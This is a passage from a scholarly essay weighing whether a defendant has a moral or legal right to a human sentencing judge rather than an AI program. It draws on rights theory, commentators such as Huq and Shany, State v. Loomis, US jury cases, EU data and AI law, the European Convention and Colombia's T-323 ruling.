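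On the rival *will theory*, which H. L. A. Hart defended, a person with a right controls someone else's duty. A lender, for example, can insist on repayment or forgive the debt. If the burglar has a right to a judge on this theory, he must be able to waive it and let the program sentence him. A law that sent all defendants before a judge, whether or not they wanted one, would impose a duty on officials without giving defendants a right on this theory.

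An interest theorist can accept that people can't waive some rights. Nobody can sell himself into slavery, because that would destroy the interest that his right to freedom protects. The interest theory also better explains the rights of defendants who can't make decisions for themselves. A man with severe dementia can't control anyone's duties, so on the will theory he seems to have no rights, yet he needs protection in court more than most people do. The interest theory is therefore the better guide here, though the will theory is useful for asking who should have the choice.

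Four questions follow from the interest theory:

1. Is the interest the defendant's own?
2. Is it weighty enough to put the state under a duty?
3. Can only a human decision satisfy it?
4. Is the cost to other people bearable?

A ground supports a right to a human decision only if the answer to every question is yes. If the interest belongs to the victims, the right may be theirs and not the burglar's. If a machine could satisfy the interest, the burglar may have a right to a good machine rather than to a human decision.

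The accuracy objection fails on the third question. The burglar has a strong interest in not spending longer in prison than he should, but that interest entitles him to whichever sentencer does better, whether a judge or a program. He can refuse a program on this ground as long as nobody has shown that it sets sentences as well as judges do, but he would lose that argument if the evidence changed.

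The defendant also has a strong interest in being given reasons, because he can't challenge a sentence he doesn't understand. Meeting that interest requires people who can revise the rules when he shows that the rules are wrong, but those people don't have to set his initial sentence.

Condemnation mostly serves the victims and the public. The burglar has a smaller interest in it, which his conviction and what the court tells him may satisfy.

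That leaves reciprocity, the interest in being judged by someone who lives under the same law and could face the same punishment. This interest belongs to the burglar, and no current AI system can satisfy it, although lawmakers who would be sentenced by the same program if convicted might satisfy part of it. It is hard to say how much this interest should count. One test is to ask how many extra weeks in prison a reasonable defendant would accept to be sentenced by a judge, and many would probably accept none.

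Whether defendants would trade a human judge for a shorter sentence may be the wrong test of how much having one matters. Many people might sell their vote in a national election for a modest sum, since one vote almost never changes the result, but few would conclude that the right to vote is trivial. That right matters because it gives each citizen the same standing as the others, and being judged by a fellow citizen may matter in the same way. However, people who can't vote know that they have been left out, while it is less obvious that a burglar loses his standing as a citizen when a fair program sentences everyone.

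| Ground | His own interest? | Weighty enough? | Only a human decision? | Cost bearable? | What he can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes | No | Not if judges make more errors | The more accurate sentencer |
| Reasons | Yes | Yes | No, but people must be able to revise the rules | Usually | Reasons he can contest |
| Condemnation | In part | Perhaps for victims | No, if public agents control the program | Usually | Very little |
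| Reciprocity | Yes | Disputed | Yes, for now | Usually | A judge, if the interest is weighty enough |

States can usually afford to give defendants a human judge because they already pay for judges. Doing so would become harder to justify if a program proved much more accurate than judges, since other defendants would then serve wrong sentences so that everyone could have a judge.

### Huq's case against the right

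Huq considers four possible justifications for a right to a human decision and rejects them all. He first asks what the right would require. People choose a program's goal and the data it learns from, so every machine decision would already satisfy a right to some human involvement. He concludes that the right must be to have a person make a judgement after the program has dealt with the individual's case.

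He also refuses to rest the argument on words like "dignity" unless someone explains them. According to a survey he cites, the US Supreme Court has used that word in five senses.

**Accuracy.** The first justification is that people make fewer mistakes than machines. Huq answers that machines will often make fewer at tasks either can do, such as predicting who will reoffend. Like Thomsen, he adds that people's mistakes can also fall mostly on one group. He also notes that US courts don't treat every wrong decision as a rights violation. Even the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt allows some innocent people to be convicted. In his view, a defendant can complain about a flawed system, but not merely because it got his case wrong.

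The second justification for a right to a human decision is that people should be able to take part in decisions about themselves. Some writers value participation even when it changes nothing, because it shows respect. Huq replies that appearing before a human official can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger discusses your failings in public and may dislike you. He notes that users of a therapy program called Woebot found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

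That is a fair warning that human contact doesn't always show respect. But people use a therapy program to get help, while the burglar is in court so that someone can judge him. He may also prefer a stranger's dislike, which he can see and complain about, to a process in which nobody has a view of him. People will differ about this, which is a reason to let them choose.

Participation can also correct mistakes. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official looked into her case and found the mistake. Her story seems to show why everyone should be able to ask for a human decision.

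Huq thinks Catherine Taylor's case supports human review less than it seems to. People who review a machine's decisions also overturn correct ones, and they can't easily tell an honest complaint from a dishonest one. Those who ask for a review may be richer or better informed rather than have the best cases. In one study, when probation officers overrode a risk tool, the predictions became less accurate overall. More human review could therefore be what another scholar calls "undue process", a procedure that harms the people it is meant to protect. Huq would prefer to audit the whole system and correct its data, because that would also help other people in Taylor's position.

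His main evidence about sentencing is what happened after 2005, when the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. He treats the guidelines as a simple algorithm and the judges' new freedom to depart from them as human review. One study found that differences between judges doubled, so that a defendant could get six more months just for coming before a harsh judge. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew.

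These results are a good argument against giving judges a lot of discretion, but they don't show that a machine should set sentences. Judges sentenced every defendant both before and after 2005, but they had much less freedom to depart from the guidelines before then. A burglar could therefore have a right to be sentenced by a judge without having a right to one with wide discretion. The growth in racial disparities is worrying, but the greater variation between judges shows only that sentences became less consistent. It doesn't show that the average sentence moved further from the just one.

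**Reasoned and individualised state action.** The third justification concerns how a state should treat people, whatever the result. Some argue that it should act only for reasons it can give. Huq replies that states often act without giving reasons, for example when a court refuses to hear an appeal. Where reasons matter, he thinks a program's designers can supply them in advance by choosing its goal and the facts it uses. Reasons fixed in code may even be harder to manipulate than a judge's. But, as with condemnation, this works for written rules and not for a language model, because its designers never decide that planning a burglary should add six months to a sentence.

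Others argue that the state should treat each person as an individual, not as a member of a statistical group. Like Bracanović, Huq accepts group evidence for predictions but is more doubtful about using it to establish what someone did. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because it usually is. A friend believes the same because she is looking at it, so her belief depends on the screen's actual colour in a way that his doesn't. If both are wrong, he was just unlucky, but her mistake suggests a problem with her eyesight.

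A program that assumed the burglar had planned his crime, because most daytime burglars do, would be like the laptop's owner. Huq sees this mainly as a failure to deter. If courts will assume a burglar planned his crime whether or not he did, the threat of punishment gives him no reason not to plan. Since deterrence is the state's concern, Huq doubts that an individual could base a right on it.

That conclusion seems hasty. A burglar who acted on impulse has a complaint of his own if he serves six extra months because of what other burglars did. But he would have the same complaint against a judge who sentenced him on the same basis, and Huq points out that a program can also use evidence about the individual. The burglar can therefore demand a decision based on evidence about him, but not necessarily a human one.

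The last justification is that machine decisions could harm society as a whole. Because these decisions are cheap, a state may make more of them. If each prison sentence needed less of a judge's time, for example, lawmakers might find it easier to imprison more people. Machines may also give governments more power over citizens and stop the law from developing case by case.

Huq takes these dangers seriously but denies that an individual right is a good answer to them. A right helps only if people use it, and individuals acting separately rarely use it in a way that changes who holds power. There is another reason to agree with him, based on the first of the four questions. If letting machines set too many sentences would damage the courts over twenty years, every citizen has an interest in preventing that, and the burglar's interest is no greater than anyone else's. The state may have a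 duty to keep judges, but it wouldn't owe that duty to the burglar in particular.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively suggests a different right, a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". A program would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the usual standards of its industry and respect due process, privacy and equality. People could go to court if it didn't.

This proposal is useful for risk scores. A score is *calibrated* if, among people it gives a 35 per cent chance of reoffending, about 35 per cent do reoffend. Researchers can at least try to check this, whereas no later event shows whether 26 months was the right sentence. The burglar could still demand clean data and equal treatment, and object if his postcode changed his sentence.

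Huq also limits his argument by saying that machines shouldn't make decisions that involve morally charged judgements. He thinks they aren't suited to them, and he doesn't expect that to change in the foreseeable future. Deciding how much punishment someone deserves is such a judgement. His article therefore argues against a general right to a human decision, but it gives little support to letting a machine choose the burglar's sentence.

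Huq presents this as a technical limit on what machines should do, not as anyone's right. On the interest theory, however, the limit may amount to a right. If a method is unfit for moral judgements, a defendant whose liberty depends on such a judgement has a weighty interest in the state not using that method. As long as judges are the only fit alternative, he has a claim to a judge. That claim would last only as long as the technical limit does. Huq had in mind programs that make predictions from past data. A language model can now write a long moral argument about a burglary, though nobody has shown that its judgement is good.

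### Ober and Tasioulas's qualified right

A right that might still hold as technology improves needs a different basis. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) propose a new human right to a human decision in some matters that significantly affect a person's rights, duties or basic interests. Their examples include prison sentences, hiring, loans, welfare benefits, university admissions and priority for medical treatment.

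The right could require the state to keep AI from making some decisions at all. For others, the state could let AI decide as long as people could opt out in advance or appeal to a human afterwards. Ober and Tasioulas mean this as a moral right that each person holds, which could then become part of international law.

They accept that there is a serious case for machine decisions. Fast, cheap decisions could help people whose legal rights now mean little because no court will hear them. They cite estimates that only 46 per cent of people live under the protection of the rule of law, and that 30 million cases are waiting in India and 100 million in Brazil.

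Arguments about errors and bias can support the right, but Ober and Tasioulas don't want it to depend on them, because the machines may improve. They rely mainly on three values that Tasioulas also defends elsewhere: explainability, accountability and solidarity. Lex Machina, their example of a program that lacks explainability, predicts the results of patent cases about as well as leading patent lawyers do. But it uses facts such as the judge's name and the amount of money at stake, which can't justify a ruling for either side. They accept that the officials who choose a program are accountable for it, but less directly than a judge who has considered the case. They add that even a conscious machine that could make its own choices would lack solidarity with the defendant, because it wouldn't share his human condition.

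These values don't all support the same right. A program whose stated reasons really determined its sentences would satisfy the demand for explainability. A conscious machine that could choose its actions might satisfy the demand for accountability. Only solidarity would still require a human being, so a permanent right to a human judge would have to be based on it.

Solidarity gives the burglar a stronger claim to a human decision than it gives most people on the list. If a bank's program fairly refuses a man a loan, he doesn't seem to lose anything because the program lacks fellow feeling. Prison is different because the state is deliberately making someone suffer, and a human judge can understand what that is like. This explains why the burglar might want a human judge, but Ober and Tasioulas say less about why the state must provide one even when doing so has serious drawbacks.

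They admit that they haven't conclusively defended a right to a human decision. They want citizens, with help from experts, to choose which decisions it covers, and they accept that cultures may choose differently. They also don't want to exclude AI judges from every case.

The value of a human decision may also depend on the country's judges. Stern points out that where politics influences the courts, people can't be confident that a judge has stated all the reasons for a decision, so AI may have advantages there that it lacks elsewhere. She adds that a government could influence the program as well. A burglar in such a country might have more reason to want a program free of political influence than a judge who takes orders, but if the government controls both, neither will give him a fair sentence.

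### Shany's case for new human rights

The international lawyer Yuval Shany (2025), in *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, includes a right to a human decision among seven new rights for the age of AI. He thinks existing human rights law covers some problems, such as arbitrary or discriminatory decisions, but largely leaves out what he calls the inhumanity of AI systems. For example, international law forbids inhuman treatment, but nobody has yet interpreted that as a right to be treated by humans.

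Some human rights lawyers worry about *rights inflation*, in which adding new rights weakens existing ones. Shany replies that law has adapted to new conditions before, citing the recent recognition of a right to a healthy environment. He also worries about stretching old rights to cover problems they weren't written for. For now, he recommends a non-binding document, partly because he thinks states are likely to accept only that, and partly because elected bodies should help write any binding one.

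He gives two kinds of reasons for the right. Some concern faults that better systems might not have, such as bias and unreliability. As with accuracy, these reasons support a human decision only while the faults remain. The others would apply even to a reliable system. He thinks an AI system treats a person as a set of data, not as a unique moral agent, and that having to submit to a machine's authority may be humiliating.

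Huq would answer that facing a judge can be humiliating too. Some people may find it degrading to be judged by a machine, and others by a person. Shany can allow for this difference because he thinks the law should start by respecting each person's choice to opt out of AI decisions. An opt-out protects the first group without forcing a judge on anyone else.

Shany's proposed right would cover recommendations that officials routinely follow, so a state couldn't avoid it by having a judge sign whatever the program suggests. A state could still limit the right by law for a legitimate purpose, if the limit was necessary and proportionate. He mentions parking tickets and tax calculations as decisions that people may reasonably expect a machine to make. A prison sentence is very different from these, and he names the encounter between judge and defendant as one that the right should protect.

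### A defendant who would do better with the machine

Suppose the judge would give the burglar 26 months and the program would give him 20, and he asks for the program. If he has a right to a judge, it would be strange to use that right to keep him in prison for six more months.

On the will theory, the burglar can waive his right to a human judge. But waiving it doesn't entitle him to be sentenced by the program, and he needs a separate reason for that. Similarly, a defendant may decline the lawyer the state offers him, but the state doesn't then have to give him whatever he would like instead.

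Accuracy might be that reason. If 20 months is the just sentence, the burglar has a strong complaint about serving 26. Shany thinks people may sometimes have good reason to insist on an AI system when it offers better quality than a human could, and the first right he proposes is a right of access to such systems. But if 26 months is just, the burglar only wants a lighter sentence than he deserves, and nobody has a duty to give him that. Since there is no agreed way to tell which sentence is just, he has no claim to the program's sentence merely because it is shorter.

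If a state let defendants see both sentences and choose one, punishment would also become more lenient without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that judges give a certain kind of burglar 24 months on average, with a standard deviation of 8 months, and the program always gives 24. If the judges' sentences follow a bell curve and each burglar picks the shorter sentence, the average falls to about 21 months. Someone who thinks current sentences are too long might welcome that, but it would be better to shorten them openly.

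The state can avoid this effect by making him choose before he knows the judge's sentence. He would probably still know something, because if the program were published, his lawyer could look up the sentence it gives and compare it with what local judges usually give. A burglar with a good lawyer would therefore choose better than one without. Huq similarly expects wealth and knowledge to affect who asks for a human review.

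Allowing people to waive the right could also lead to longer sentences for those who keep it. To save judges' time, prosecutors might offer three months off to anyone who accepts the program. A burglar who insists on a judge would then serve three extra months. A will theorist may see nothing wrong with this, since the burglar still controls the choice. On the interest theory, the state has made him serve extra time for something it already owed him.

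Shany thinks consent isn't enough to let machines decide alone in criminal cases, because society has its own interest in keeping people involved. He also says that, with proper safeguards, the state should respect a clear preference for AI when possible. These positions are in tension but compatible, because the burglar can give up his own objection but not one that belongs to the victims or the public. If their objection is a good one, the state might be justified in making him go before a judge, but it should say that it is doing so for their sake and not to protect his rights.

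### A year on remand

In the second case, the burglar has pleaded guilty and is on *remand*, which means held in custody until trial or, as here, sentencing. The court is so far behind that a judge can't sentence him for a year, but the program could do it tomorrow.

Many countries count time on remand towards the sentence. If his does, and he gets 26 months either way, he will leave prison on the same day. Waiting a year still harms him, because he doesn't know when he will get out and may miss courses or early release that are open only to sentenced prisoners. The delay is much worse for a shoplifter who should get four months. If she also waits a year in custody, she will have served eight months too many by the time she is sentenced.

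The program wouldn't help everyone on remand. A defendant who denies the charge is waiting for a trial, and a program that only sets sentences can't decide whether he is guilty. He would benefit only if judges used the time they saved on sentencing other people to hold trials.

The shoplifter's interest in liberty clearly outweighs her interest in a human decision. If the law made her wait for a judge in the name of her right to a human decision, it would harm the person it was supposed to protect. Any plausible version of the right must therefore let her accept the program's sentence, unless the state can find a better solution.

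A state can often deal with a backlog without forcing machine sentencing on people who want a judge. A judge could release a defendant until her hearing, a decision that would take much less time than sentencing her. The state could also hire more judges. On Shany's test, a limit on the right has to be necessary, so a government that hadn't tried these measures couldn't use the backlog to justify denying people a judge. A poor country with millions of waiting cases might have a better excuse than a rich one that had closed its courts to save money.

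Letting people choose would also help those who want a judge. Suppose 500 people are waiting and the court can sentence ten a week. Ignoring new arrivals, the last person waits 50 weeks. If 300 accept the program, the last of the other 200 waits 20 weeks. Keeping the right for everyone causes less delay because many people don't use it.

But a defendant who must choose between a program tomorrow and a judge in a year is hardly choosing freely, especially if she is in a cell. If the state caused the delay, it can't treat her acceptance of the program as proof that she doesn't care who sentences her. It could reduce the pressure by giving her the program's sentence now and the chance to have a judge review it soon afterwards, which is one form of the right that Ober and Tasioulas propose. For a four-month term, the review would have to come within weeks, because after a year she would already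 have served the sentence.

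## What courts and legislatures already require

Even if the burglar has no moral right to a human judge, his state's law may give him a legal right to one. Some laws explicitly require a human decision. More often, lawmakers wrote the rules when every judge was human, and courts would have to decide whether those rules exclude a machine.

The rules also differ in legal force. Constitutions, statutes, treaties and the rulings of higher courts are binding on the officials they cover, while reports by UN experts and most international guidelines are only advisory. Many of the clearest calls for a human judge appear in non-binding documents.

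### State v. Loomis

The leading American case, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), concerns a risk score, not an automated sentence. Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider them.

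The report officials prepared for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to consecutive terms totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

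Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his constitutional right to due process. The company that made it treated the formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether his score was accurate. The score also described people like him rather than him as an individual, and it took his sex into account. An expert witness said the judge couldn't know whether the program had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

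On secrecy, Loomis relied on earlier cases in which courts had used reports that defendants weren't allowed to see. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin thought his case was different because he and the judge had seen the same scores. He could also check the 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times the police had arrested him, and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. That would help a burglar whose file contained another man's conviction, but not one whose score was too high because the formula gave some fact too much weight.

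The court took the complaint about group data more seriously. It accepted that COMPAS can identify a high-risk group but not a particular high-risk person, and that a sentence determined by the score would raise due process problems. It rejected the complaint about COMPAS's use of sex, because including sex seemed to make the predictions more accurate and Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him.

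The court concluded that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe the sentence should be. The score may inform a decision about whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the determining factor. Judges must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. The court called risk tools "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, because predicting crime serves only some of the purposes of punishment.

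Any report that contains COMPAS scores must now list these limits and warn the judge that:

- the company has refused to disclose how the program weighs the factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has tested the program on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
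- the developers designed it for prison and probation officials, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update these warnings as evidence came in, for example by removing the fourth if someone carried out a Wisconsin study.

The higher court upheld Loomis's sentence, accepting the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same one without the scores. A judge can say that sincerely and still be wrong about what influenced him. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The distinction is real, but an appeal court would find it hard to enforce, since a judge who relied on the score could write the same reasons as one who only considered it.

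Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of the tool in open court. She noted that her colleagues had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The company that makes COMPAS had offered to file a brief, but the court refused.

Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. His petition, summarised in SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, again objected to the secret formula and the use of sex as a factor, and added a complaint about race. The Court declined in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling doesn't bind other states. At the time of that ruling, Kentucky law required sentencing judges to consider risk assessment results.

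In Wisconsin, then, a risk score can't determine the burglar's sentence. But the court's reasons concern what such scores measure, and they don't clearly apply to a program like Thomsen's, which would add months for planning and subtract them for a guilty plea. A broader obstacle is a 1971 Wisconsin rule, which the court repeated, that a sentence needs "an explained judicial reasoning process". A program that printed its calculation would explain the sentence, but the rule wasn't written with such programs in mind, so it's unclear whether the calculation would count as *judicial* reasoning.

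### What an American jury must decide

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives people accused of serious crimes the right to a jury. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that this right covers any fact that raises the maximum sentence, other than an earlier conviction. A jury must find such a fact beyond reasonable doubt unless the defendant admits it.

In *Blakely v. Washington* (2004), the defendant had pleaded guilty to kidnapping his estranged wife. On the facts he had admitted, the state's binding guidelines allowed an ordinary sentence of up to 53 months, but the judge decided that he had acted with deliberate cruelty and sentenced him to 90 months. The Supreme Court held that Blakely was entitled to have a jury decide whether he had acted with deliberate cruelty. A year later, in *United States v. Booker*, the Court applied the same principle to the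 federal sentencing guidelines and made them advisory. Huq discusses the effects of that change.

This would be a serious problem for a state that made a program's output binding. Suppose the program adds six months if the burglar planned his crime. It would then work like the guidelines in *Blakely*, because the court's maximum sentence would be six months shorter without a finding of planning. Unless the burglar admitted planning when he pleaded guilty, a jury would apparently have to decide whether he had. The months added for his earlier theft conviction would fall under the exception. *Alleyne v. United States* (2013) extended the rule to facts that raise a mandatory minimum, so the state couldn't avoid it by treating the program's output as a minimum sentence instead of a maximum.

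If the program only recommended a sentence, the difficulty would disappear, because the judge could decide for herself whether the burglar had planned the crime, as long as she stayed within the one to four years his conviction allowed.

The jury right requires that people establish certain facts, because the Constitution puts the community between the accused and the state. It doesn't give anyone the right to have a person choose the length of a sentence. Once a jury had found every fact that mattered, a program could apply the sentencing rules to those facts without infringing the jury right.

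Article III of the Constitution is another obstacle to AI sentencing in federal courts. It gives the judicial power to courts whose judges "hold their Offices during good Behaviour" and receive a salary that Congress can't cut. Those terms only make sense for people, but they exist to keep judges independent, and they don't apply to the state courts that try most burglaries.

### Mandatory sentences

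The US Supreme Court has recognized a constitutional right to individual consideration in sentencing only for the most severe punishments. An opponent of automated sentencing might argue that the Constitution gives every offender this right, and that only a person can provide such consideration.

In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the death penalty automatic for first-degree murder. The leading opinion held that the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, requires a court to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before imposing a death sentence. A law that skipped this step treated people as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass", a phrase that critics of AI sentencing could readily use.

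But the Court refused to extend the principle to prison sentences. Ronald Harmelin had no earlier felony convictions when police found 672 grams of cocaine in his car. Michigan law imposed life without parole on anyone who possessed 650 grams or more, and the judge could not consider whether he deserved less. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four. The majority held that the right to individual consideration in *Woodson* applies only to death sentences, because death is different from every other punishment.

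The Court later made an exception for children. *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) concerned two boys serving life without parole for killings that took place when they were 14. The Court held that a state can't make this sentence mandatory for anyone under 18, because whoever sentences a child must be able to take youth into account. But in *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the Court held that a judge with discretion to impose a lesser sentence doesn't have to find that the child is beyond reform, or explain why he chose life without parole.

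None of these exceptions comes close to covering an adult burglar. The US Constitution would almost certainly allow lawmakers to fix the sentence for house burglary at 26 months, so it would be strange if it forbade a program that considered the burglar's remorse when setting his sentence. State law can give him more protection. Wisconsin's courts, for example, call individual sentencing a "cornerstone" of the state's criminal law.

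These cases also don't settle whether a human must weigh the defendant's circumstances, since a program might be able to take account of a murderer's childhood. *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985) offers more support for a human decision. A prosecutor had told jurors that their death sentence wouldn't be final, because a higher court would automatically review it. The Supreme Court overturned the sentence because the state had led the jurors to believe that responsibility for it lay elsewhere. A judge who reads out whatever a program recommends may believe the same thing. But *Caldwell* is another death penalty case, and the Court has given no sign that it would apply the rule to a 26-month sentence for burglary.

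A legislature can require that a human decide sentences without waiting for the courts. A 2025 Virginia statute requires the judge or other responsible official to make every sentencing decision, and forbids any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". AI tools can still make recommendations, which defendants can challenge. The statute is much clearer than the constitutional cases, but Virginia's lawmakers could repeal it next year.

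### European data protection law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions, but it doesn't forbid automated prison sentences, because it doesn't cover the authorities that prosecute crimes and carry out criminal penalties when they process data for those purposes. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them, as a prison sentence does, or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises with suitable safeguards.

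A companion law from the same year, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers them instead. Its Article 11 requires EU member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises such decisions and provides appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

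European data protection law forbids automated sentences unless a legislature authorises them. If one did, the burglar could insist that a human intervene, but not that a human decide first. This is close to the weaker version of Ober and Tasioulas's right, under which people can appeal from a machine to a person. The Directive's preamble adds that the burglar should be able to give his side, receive an explanation and challenge the decision.

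Enforcing Article 11 would also be awkward. The Directive applies to criminal courts, but data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. An offender who wanted to complain about an automated sentence would therefore have to go to the judiciary, which might itself have introduced the sentencing program.

Having a judge sign every sentence might not be enough for a state to avoid both laws. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The case was about credit and the GDPR, but Article 11 uses very similar words. By the same reasoning, a program that recommends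 sentences might be making automated decisions if judges nearly always follow it, as Taylor's Judge Joe does.

France has an older and stricter rule. Since 1978, its data protection law has barred courts from basing any decision that involves judging a person's conduct on automated processing meant to assess his personality. Lawmakers wrote the rule out of concern about profiling, and a sentence based on a risk score would probably break it. A program that applied a published tariff to the facts of a burglary might not, because it would assess the offender's conduct rather than his personality.

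### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. This would include a program that recommended a 26-month sentence for a burglar, but not one that only removed names from judgments or helped manage the court's paperwork.

Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. These duties don't yet apply to AI systems used in courts. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027.

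An official could oversee a program that sentenced a thousand burglars without deciding each sentence, stepping in only when something looked wrong. The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers could also have required a judge to confirm every sentence, but the Act's binding articles contain no such requirement.

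The EU's AI Act calls for a human decision only in its preamble. Recital 61 accepts that AI can support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts to interpret an EU law but can't create a duty that the articles leave out. The articles refer to systems that *assist* a judicial authority, which suggests that the drafters took a human judge for granted. A defender of automated sentencing could argue from this wording that the Act regulates only advisory systems and leaves automated ones to national law. The stronger argument is that the Act covers both, because lawmakers would hardly impose strict duties on a program that advises a judge and none on one that replaces the judge. The EU's courts haven't ruled on the question.

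If a court uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects the burglar, the Act also gives him a right to have the court explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. This serves his interest in knowing the reasons, but the right would apply even if a judge had made the final choice.

### Article 6 and the argument from dignity

All 46 members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 entitles anyone who faces a criminal charge to a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The article doesn't require the tribunal to be human, which the drafters had no reason to mention in 1950.

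Article 6 applies to sentencing. In *V. v. the United Kingdom* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a boy who, at ten, had killed a toddler. A government minister had set the minimum time he must serve at 15 years, longer than the judges had recommended. The Court held that fixing this term was a sentencing decision and that a minister, who isn't independent of the government, couldn't make it. A sentencing program would also lack independence if a ministry could adjust it whenever a case became unpopular. But this objection wouldn't apply if the judiciary controlled the program, so it doesn't show that the sentencer must be a person.

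In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, which includes both technical competence and moral integrity. A program might be competent, but it is hard to see what moral integrity would mean in a machine that has no self-interest and can't be tempted. Opponents of AI sentencing would have difficulty relying on this judgment, however, because the Court was deciding which people a government may appoint as judges and had not been asked whether a judge must be a person.

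The most ambitious argument for reading Article 6 as a right to a human judge starts from dignity. The European Court has called respect for human dignity "the very essence of the Convention". In *Vinter and others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), it relied partly on dignity to hold that the ban on inhuman punishment entitles prisoners serving life to some prospect of release and a way to have their sentences reviewed, although neither is mentioned in the Convention. The Court could perhaps use similar reasoning to hold that a "tribunal" under Article 6 must include a human judge.

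A principle of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court may explain why being sentenced by a machine would violate the burglar's dignity. The state may not treat a person as a mere object of court proceedings, and he must be able to speak and to influence the result. On the dignity reading, a burglar who pleads with a program is only giving it data, so he is being treated as an object even if the program replies politely.

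That conclusion is debatable. If the burglar corrects a mistake in his file and gets four months less, he has influenced the result. A judge bound by a fixed 26-month term can listen to him sympathetically but can't change the sentence. Anyone who thinks he is still treated as an object in the first case but not in the second must also assume that what matters is being heard by another person. That may be right, but it is the point in dispute, and appealing to dignity doesn't prove it.

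The Court also has a practical reason for caution, because a strict reading of dignity might endanger many of the automatic traffic fines that people now accept. It could avoid this by limiting that reading to serious cases. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), it allowed officials who aren't a tribunal to punish minor offences such as careless driving, as long as the accused can take the case to a proper court afterwards. But in *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), it refused to let an appeal excuse an ordinary criminal court of first instance from meeting Article 6. So if a tribunal must be human, a state probably couldn't let a program send the burglar to prison and offer him a judge only on appeal.

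The European Court has not yet had to decide a case about a machine judge, so whether a judge must be human remains open. The interpretation that dignity requires a human judge is a reasonable prediction of how the court might rule, but it is a weak basis for telling a government what the law already is.

### Colombia, China and India

Colombia's Constitutional Court has addressed the question more directly than any court in Europe. Its *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) arose from a dispute over health coverage, not a criminal case. The mother of an autistic boy had asked the courts to exempt him from medical charges and make his health insurer pay for transport to his treatment. The appeal judge ruled for the boy, then put questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and copied its answers into his judgment. The Constitutional Court had to consider whether a judge or a program had decided the case.

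The Corte Constitucional found that the judge had chosen his position, identified the relevant law and an earlier ruling on similar facts, and concluded that the charges were a barrier to the boy's care before he turned to ChatGPT. It therefore ruled that the program hadn't taken over his function and that there was no breach of due process. The court still criticised him for falling short on transparency and responsibility. It told judges to follow twelve principles, including human control and "non-substitution of human rationality", and gave the body that administers the judiciary four months to publish guidance.

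In Colombian law, due process includes the right to a "natural judge", the competent judge designated in advance by law. According to the Corte Constitucional's press release on its ruling, *La inteligencia artificial (IA) no puede sustituir al juez* (2024), this right requires the judge to be human, and current law has no place for a machine judge. A judge can't delegate interpreting the facts and evidence, reasoning about them or adopting the decision. The case was a dispute over medical charges, and if the rule applies there, it must also apply to a prison sentence.

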